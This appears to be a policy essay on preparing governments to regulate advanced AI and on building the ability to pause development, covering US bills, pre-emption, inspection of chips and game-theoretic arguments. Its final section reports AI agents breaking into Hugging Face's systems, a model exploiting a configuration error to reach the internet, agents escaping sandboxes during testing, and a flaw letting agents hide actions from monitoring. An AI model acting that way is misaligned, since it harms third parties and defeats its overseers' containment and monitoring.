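### What governments would do now

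Winter and Bullock want governments to take steps that cost taxpayers money but barely slow companies down. Most of these steps would help governments find out what is happening.

**Disclosure and reporting.** Companies can publish information about their models, which lets outside researchers check it. They can also send it privately to an agency, which can then ask for more sensitive details. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that Winter and Bullock say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires more detailed documents.

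Once a company has to publish a safety policy, an independent auditor can check whether the policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, Illinois added a requirement for third-party audits to the disclosure, incident-reporting and whistleblower rules that the state frameworks share.

**Whistleblower protection.** SB 53 protects only certain employees, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan federal bill that would cover anyone who tells the government about a serious and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law. They point out that it would probably have been legal for Anthropic to release Claude Mythos Preview without warning, even though the model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. In the EU, protection now covers people who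 report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not those who report dangers that break no EU law.

Governments need their own staff who can test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the Center in law and fund it properly. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

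**Security.** A government cannot control how people use a model if a foreign state has stolen its weights. Winter and Bullock recommend detailed voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of its contracts and grants.

They call this strategy radical because they think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, the 5 per cent chance that it helps would justify the cost many times over. Whether it would depends on how much the measure could help. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of lowering the risk of a $10 trillion loss. If success would lower that risk by one percentage point, the programme is worth $5 billion on average. If success would lower it by a tenth of a point, the programme is worth $500 million,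 half what it costs. The argument is convincing for hiring a few hundred good engineers, which is cheap, but it does not remove the need to compare costs with benefits.

Political capital is scarcer than money. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a state law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and allowing whistleblowers to sue. Winter and Bullock consider similar measures nearly free. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate leader, and the bill then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

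The main attempt to put such measures into federal law is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require safety policies, incident reports and audits. Congress had not passed it by early December. A June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the official summary of the July bill lists none.

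### Definitions that an agency can revise

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it is so far below $100 million that it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. If SB 1047 had become law, correcting the threshold would have taken another bill and probably many months.

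Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and revise the definition. Earlier versions of SB 1047 did something similar. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them. Flexible rules usually have this drawback, since a regulator that can easily extend a rule to a new danger can also extend it to a company that had relied on being exempt.

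The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with large revenues and AI budgets. A new Commerce Department official could raise these thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which mentions no power to lower them. Raising a threshold keeps smaller companies exempt as computing gets cheaper, but a regulator would need to lower it to cover a cheap and dangerous model. As introduced, the bill would mainly allow thresholds to rise, which is not the flexibility SB 1047 needed.

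### Rules with a trigger

Winter and Bullock also recommend if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a law could require a developer to meet a strict security standard before releasing a model if tests show that the model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Until then, the rule costs companies almost nothing, and they can plan for it. The government acquires an option now and states in advance when it will exercise it.

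A made-up example shows when this is better than regulating immediately. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, in which case it will do harm of 300 if nobody restricts it. A rule costs 20 while it is in force and prevents all the harm. Adopting the rule now costs 20, and never adopting it costs 30 on average. Now suppose the rule takes effect only if government tests raise an alarm, and that the tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. The average cost is then

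0.1 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 300) + 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 9.4.

Each row of the table changes only what it mentions, and lower is better.

| Change | Rule now | Rule with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9.4 |
| The tests catch only 30 per cent of dangerous systems | 20 | 23.4 |
| The government acts on only half of the alarms | 20 | 19.7 |
| By the time of the alarm, the rule can prevent only 60 per cent of the harm | 20 | 19.0 |
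| Both of the previous two changes | 20 | 24.5 |
| A rule written now would prevent only half of the harm | 35 | 9.4 |

The last row shows Winter and Bullock's case against early rules, which is that a badly designed rule can be worse than none. The second row supports their case for preparation, because a government with poor tests would do better to regulate now. People who dislike early rules therefore have the strongest reason to fund good tests. The third and fourth rows show the strategy's weak points. Either problem alone removes nearly all the advantage of waiting, and both together make waiting a mistake.

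Whether the government acts on an alarm depends partly on who declares it. A developer knows most about its own model but has billions of dollars at stake. Independent auditors may not want to lose a client. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia told a panel Utah's lawmakers were considering how to avoid this problem when companies choose and pay their own auditors. An agency answers to politicians who may want the technology to go ahead.

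A precise trigger is harder to dispute, because anyone with the accounts can check whether a model cost $100 million to train. But it can go out of date, as SB 1047's would have. A broad trigger such as "serious danger" stays relevant, but people will argue each time about whether it has been met.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce broad grounds to act against a model, but with procedural limits. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for instance because the model helped somebody release a weapon or escaped its developer's control. The largest developers would have to retain licensed auditors, and an auditor who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A provisional order would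 expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

These limits protect companies from a rash Secretary but offer less protection against one who does nothing, because restrictions end unless the Secretary keeps renewing them, and no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. Congress could instead have an auditor's referral restrict a model until the Secretary finds it safe. That would make missed dangers less likely but false alarms more harmful.

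### Pre-empting state laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Winter and Bullock expect Congress to pre-empt some state AI rules eventually, because companies offer the same models nationwide and only the federal government can develop enough expertise. They object to pre-empting state rules before there is a federal rule to replace them.

In 2025 the House passed a version of a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock argue that such a ban would have been hard to undo. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it probably would not have repealed the ban or soon put anything in its place. If Congress waits instead, it can see which state laws cause trouble and override those. A mistaken ban is therefore harder to correct than a bad state law, because the country cannot recover the years in which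 states were barred from acting.

Industry replies that waiting has costs too. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the trade group's chief economist counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The count covers all kinds of AI laws, whereas Winter and Bullock are discussing rules on developing the most advanced models, and few such rules exist. Conflicting rules can still be a serious burden, especially for a small company that cannot afford lawyers in every state.

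Since the Senate vote, attempts at pre-emption have come mainly from the executive branch (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. These actions may affect what states do even though none of them is a statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and the AI company xAI.

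Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's June congressional draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years. A temporary ban on such laws, like a treaty with an expiry date, reduces option value less than a permanent one. But Fiefia told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The July bill was narrower and would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers only in the areas it regulated itself, including audits and incident reporting. This is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend, because it would have replaced state rules with federal rules on the same subject. But it would still have prevented states from going further if the federal rules proved too weak.

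In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she might proceed without Obernolte. A floor preserves more options than a ceiling, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stronger, which is not obvious when a state requires faster incident reports than the federal law but less thorough audits. None of the three speakers on Fiefia's panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

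### Objections that Winter and Bullock answer

A government with the power to regulate may use it too soon. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and say that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They add that most of their proposed measures only help governments learn, and so are hard to abuse. This is a good argument for testing and whistleblower protection, but it would not cover the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which go beyond anything they propose.

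Flexible rules can also weaken democratic control. An agency can act faster without first inviting public comments, and it can revise a definition without a vote in Congress. Winter and Bullock say governments have to balance flexibility against democratic control, and that an unprepared government may act far less democratically. They cite a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the United States will suddenly take over the most advanced AI development in a secret project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

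The objection they take most seriously is that a government could use its new powers to entrench itself or punish opponents. They think the US Department of War was already abusing emergency powers in a contract dispute with Anthropic when it threatened to exclude the company from defence supply chains and to make it modify a model. In a real emergency, people might also want a government to be able to do both. They therefore left broader emergency powers out of their proposals, and they suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

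A reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, thinks American politics makes the strategy difficult at present. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, and the president can now remove its members at will. The reader doubts that such an agency can build up the expert staff and variety of ideas that the strategy needs. Winter and Bullock count it as an advantage that an agency with authority over AI can also pre-empt state rules. But the commission's statement on state laws, issued two days after the ruling, suggests that an administration opposed to regulation could use that authority to remove the states' options while leaving its own unused.

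Others think competing private regulators could handle most oversight, with companies choosing among them. Winter and Bullock like the idea, but they point out that its leading advocates still want a government office to license those regulators, and that a voluntary association cannot force a reckless company to comply.

### What waiting can cost

Winter and Bullock discuss how hard it is to remove a bad rule, but say much less about how hard it can be to remove a technology. Suppose hospitals spend five years arranging their work around an AI system and stop training staff to work without it. If a prepared regulator then discovers a serious fault, it would have the information and legal authority to withdraw the system, but that option would be too harmful to use because patients could die. Collingridge wanted to keep the technology changeable, and preparing the government only partly achieves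 that. Rules requiring hospitals to keep a working alternative might do more, though they would impose the kind of burden that Winter and Bullock want to avoid.

Industries can also gain political influence as they grow, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether this makes regulation less likely. Public concern grew too. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the technology industry had asked him to veto. So waiting may increase the political will to regulate even as it makes some regulations more expensive.

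The other danger is that a government prepares and then never acts. If Congress is too slow to repeal a bad ban, as Winter and Bullock argue, it may also be too slow to pass a good rule once the danger is clear. The strategy therefore works best if Congress authorizes an agency in advance to make binding rules, but that authority also raises the greatest worries about abuse. Bullock admits that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, and a second reader of his article calls this the harder problem.

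Companies that want no AI rules can support preparing for regulation until it leads to actual rules. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, Bullock discussed the worry that his approach is convenient for industry. The worry is weakest for reporting and testing, which agencies use every month and which can bring problems to public attention. It is stronger for powers that officials hold in reserve, because the first Secretary of Commerce to suspend a popular model would have no precedent and would anger many customers. Congress could reduce the risk of endless delay by setting deadlines for an agency to either issue a rule or publish its reasons for waiting, though those reasons might be poor.

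## Building the ability to slow or stop AI development

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model in one country. Stopping everyone who might build such a model would require rival companies and governments to cooperate, and they have no reliable way to check that the others have stopped. In 2026, many people at the AI companies asked for the tools to do this, though most did not ask for a halt.

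### Pausing now and being able to pause later

Earlier campaigners wanted to stop development itself. The open letter of March 2023, which WIRED covered in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, asked for an immediate pause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that is much smarter than people at every kind of thinking), according to the Center for AI Safety.

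The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for making it possible to stop AI development later, which he calls "building the brakes". He reasons that making AI safe takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios people will not have enough time unless they slow development down. He says that anyone who accepts this but opposes slowing down is in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

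Someone can accept this argument and still think a pause today would be a mistake, just as the traveller can buy a refundable ticket while expecting to travel. But preparing for a pause has effects even if nobody calls one. A system that tracks every advanced AI chip gives its operators information and power from the day it starts. And if countries expect a future agreement to freeze their relative positions, each has a reason to get as far ahead as it can before then.

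### What the 2026 calls asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, now wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software. The article warned that AI systems might eventually design and build their successors without people, which it called recursive self-improvement. It said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development. Anthropic promised to help build ways for developers to check on each other, and said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It did not offer to stop alone, because that would mainly change which company was in front.

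A month later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one early count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

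In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further and draft an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement, so they also describe smaller steps that could come first, starting with transparency.

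| Document | Request | When development would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's article | Ways to verify a slowdown or pause | If the other leading developers also slow down |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | US support for developing the tools | The letter leaves this open |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | A treaty led by the United States and China | As soon as it takes effect, possibly for decades |

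Some readers missed these differences. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described Anthropic's article as calling on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. It also noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public a few days earlier. In June, Fortune (2026) recalled that a Trump adviser had accused the company of using safety to slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies. Anthropic's motives do not determine whether the option is worth having, but they are a good reason not to let one company decide when to use it.

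The Internet Governance Project (2026) cites its own research to dispute the premise that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful system. If the project is right, the ability to slow or stop AI development would be less useful, though people might still want it for other dangers, such as biological weapons. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter was too soft. He says that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, someone would close it immediately.

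### Why the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in the usual way, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks the race to superintelligence may be more like a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Each will hunt the stag if he trusts the other to do so, and will otherwise settle for a hare.

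In his example, your country and a rival could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if you build it first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither of you rushes. You would rather lead the world than have your rival lead it, and you rank a world that neither of you rushed to dominate somewhere between those two outcomes.

Carlsmith does not give these worlds numerical values, but suppose they are worth 100, 40 and 70 to you and extinction is worth 0. If you rush alone, your expected value is 0.5 × 100 = 50. If both of you rush, assume each of you is equally likely to finish first.

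| Your expected result | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

If your rival holds back, you do better by holding back too, because that gives you 63 rather than 50. You do better by rushing only if your rival rushes. You can hold back without caring about your rival's welfare, and neither of you gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping.

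The result depends on how much more you value winning than a shared world. If the shared world were worth only 50 to you, holding back together would be worth 45, and you would rush no matter what your rival did. The two countries would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. With Carlsmith's probabilities, joining a slowdown makes sense for you only if the shared world is worth more than about 56 per cent as much to you as winning.

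The incentives can also favour holding back more strongly than in a stag hunt. Suppose that when both countries rush, either system could kill everyone, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that both systems are safe is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent, so rushing is worth only 0.2 × 70 = 14. Holding back is worth 16 even if your rival rushes, so it is the better choice whatever your rival does. Tan assumes that the rival will keep racing, so the "suicide region" leaves out these possibilities.

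Carlsmith warns that the people in charge may have false beliefs. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, whoever wins the race, would value rushing alone at 95 and a joint slowdown at no more than 70. It would rush in any case, and no inspection system would change that decision.

A government that does take the danger seriously still has to guess what its rival will do. With the figures in the table, it should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 57 per cent chance that its rival will too. If inspectors would spot a rival's rush early enough for the government to partly catch up, its result in that case would be 28 instead of 16, and it should hold back if the chance is above 28 per cent. Verification can therefore make restraint reasonable between countries that do not trust each other much.

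### Chips, inspectors and algorithms

Developers of the most advanced AI need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. This makes chips much easier to track than ideas. Scher and colleagues would therefore limit the number of computing operations used to train a model. They would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller projects alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so developers could not train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

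Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need physical access at first, because owners could probably evade today's remote monitoring. Inspectors might also require slow cables between chips, since training a model requires much faster connections than running one.

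The draft relies on spies and whistleblowers to find hidden facilities. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But that decision would require consensus on a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country could still use its intelligence services and treat the refusal as a bad sign, but it might have to act without proof.

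Better algorithms are harder to control than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, and after three years a single chip would be too many. They therefore want to ban research that would make general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train. They think governments could enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

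Carlsmith is less confident. At a similar rate of progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would be frightening in itself, so he expects limits on computing to work for a few years but perhaps not for decades. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty that banned it, which supports his caution.

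The draft may also have become harder to carry out since its publication. It mostly restricts training, because in August 2025 it was not clear that existing models could do much to advance AI research themselves. Anthropic's figures suggest that this is changing. If existing models can find better algorithms, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive and might be impossible. This is one of their reasons for wanting a halt soon, and it also gives people who would rather wait a reason to prepare quickly.

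### When to stop and when to start again

Even with a perfect inspection system, governments would need to decide when to use it. Anthropic's article says that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers and lifts it, and someone to judge whether developers have met the conditions.

Scher and colleagues would not wait for a warning, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests rules that could gradually slow American companies. One would make a company wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Another would set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors decide whether a company had exceeded it. The group prefers the second rule but says it would take longer to prepare.

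The AI Futures Project also thinks that the US government could already make American companies slow down, even with little time to set up a system. If so, the United States mostly lacks the will to act at home. Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about national regulation, which he compares to aircraft certification. To slow development internationally, governments would first have to build most of the system.

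A rule for resuming development must account for what people lose by waiting. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and help prevent other catastrophes. Carlsmith therefore compares the reduction in AI risk from each extra year of a pause with the other risks people face during that year. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent, and the average person's yearly risk of dying at about 0.75 per cent.

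For example, suppose the first year of a pause reduces the risk from AI by three percentage points, the second by one and a half, and each later year by half as much as the year before. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should continue the pause for about five years. Someone who counts only the lives of people now alive should stop after two or three. Nick Bostrom, who analysed the question from the second point of view, puts the average yearly risk of death at 2.5 per cent, and at that rate the pause should end after one year. These comparisons assume that safe superintelligence would remove the other risks completely, so they probably understate the case for waiting.

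On this reasoning, a pause can stop being worthwhile while AI is still quite dangerous, if further waiting no longer makes it much safer. Carlsmith therefore criticises people who would lift a pause only after something like a formal proof of safety. Scher and colleagues suggest less strict but still demanding conditions, including a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

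Someone would also have to judge the evidence. Within one country, a company can show its secrets to a regulator that does not build AI. An international regulator would probably employ people from rival countries, and each government would expect its rivals' citizens to pass its secrets home. Those secrets could speed up any hidden project and shorten the time the pause could safely last. Carlsmith mentions sharing the secrets openly, or using AI to check safety claims without revealing the secrets, but does not claim to have solved the problem.

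### Objections to a pause

Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a pause would concentrate power. A regulator that only grants or refuses permission does not need to own any AI. But if rival countries cannot agree on a neutral regulator, they may end up with one shared project, or with one country strong enough to impose its rules on the rest.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 debate that a global pause would probably need something close to a world government. She put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent if such a pause worked, and the risk of catastrophe from alignment failure at only 1 or 2 per cent. On those figures a pause is clearly a bad idea. Her estimate of tyranny would matter even to someone who accepted the risks in Carlsmith's race. Reducing the chance of extinction from 50 to 10 per cent raises the chance of survival by 40 percentage points. But if permanent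 tyranny were as bad as extinction, a 35 per cent chance of it in the futures where people survive would cancel about 31 of those points.

That comparison is unfair to the pause, because racing could also lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues argue that whoever first built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and that as few as one to ten people might control it. Others reply to Belrose that a treaty with inspections need not lead to a world government, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not. This reply is fair for a short pause that relies on tracking chips, but weaker for a decades-long research ban, which would require much more surveillance.

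A pause could also help authoritarian countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. An agreement could in principle keep every country at its current level, but Carlsmith expects that in practice democracies could lose some or all of their lead. He thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this risk, which matters because a permanent dictatorship would also be a catastrophe.

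Some critics fear that progress would build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ended. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, developers could get 27 times as much out of the same chips after three years, and society would have had no chance to adjust to the steps in between. A ban on research would reduce this backlog. Governments could also raise the limits gradually, which is closer to what Carlsmith wants. He thinks of restraint more as a series of checks, one before each new level of capability, than as a single pause.

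Belrose also argued that a pause would weaken safety research. She said that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, so they mostly produced theories, which achieved little and sometimes misled people. She expected the same to happen if researchers could not work with new models.

Recent experience partly supports her. Anthropic's article describes an experiment in which two researchers and a group of AI agents each tried to help a weaker model supervise a stronger one. In about a week, the researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weaker supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. These agents would not have existed if development had stopped in 2020. However, the method worked less well on full-sized models, and people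 had chosen the problem and how to score it.

Her argument is much stronger against pausing early than against being able to pause later. Researchers could keep studying existing models during a halt, and the more capable those models are, the more safety work each month could produce. Carlsmith hopes to use the time this way. Scher and colleagues think it would be reckless to count on this, because the models doing the safety research might themselves be untrustworthy.

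A pause might also never end. Officials could share the blame for a disaster if they lifted it too early, but few people would blame them for keeping it a year too long. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to fight any "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". An expiry date would help, but it would also let a developer prepare in secret for the day the restrictions ended.

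### What companies did with the brakes they had

A company can stop its own work without a treaty, so companies' behaviour is some evidence of whether people would use an option to slow or stop AI development. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic could withdraw this pledge as soon as it became burdensome, unlike the commitments that Schelling studied.

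That summer, however, both companies paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites this attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest risk category for hacking. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), part of this training stopped for two weeks. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

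In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, and some reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

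OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

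These pauses show that a company will stop valuable work during a race without being legally required to. But they set OpenAI back little compared with the halt that Scher and colleagues want. Eleven days is about 6 per cent of the six-month lead that they think the United States would lose by stopping alone. OpenAI also had a specific fault to repair and a way to test the repair. Nobody has a similar test for whether a superintelligence would be safe, so a company that stopped over that concern would not know when it could start again. And OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to fix and when it had done enough.

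The US government has also used its powers to restrict AI models. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials' concerns about similar capabilities forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government can therefore act quickly against a finished model, but these measures restricted access and did not stop either company from training its next model.

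Neither company has yet faced the choice in Carlsmith's example, where holding back could mean losing the race. Anthropic has said it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did, but nobody can test that until there is a way to verify that the rivals have paused.
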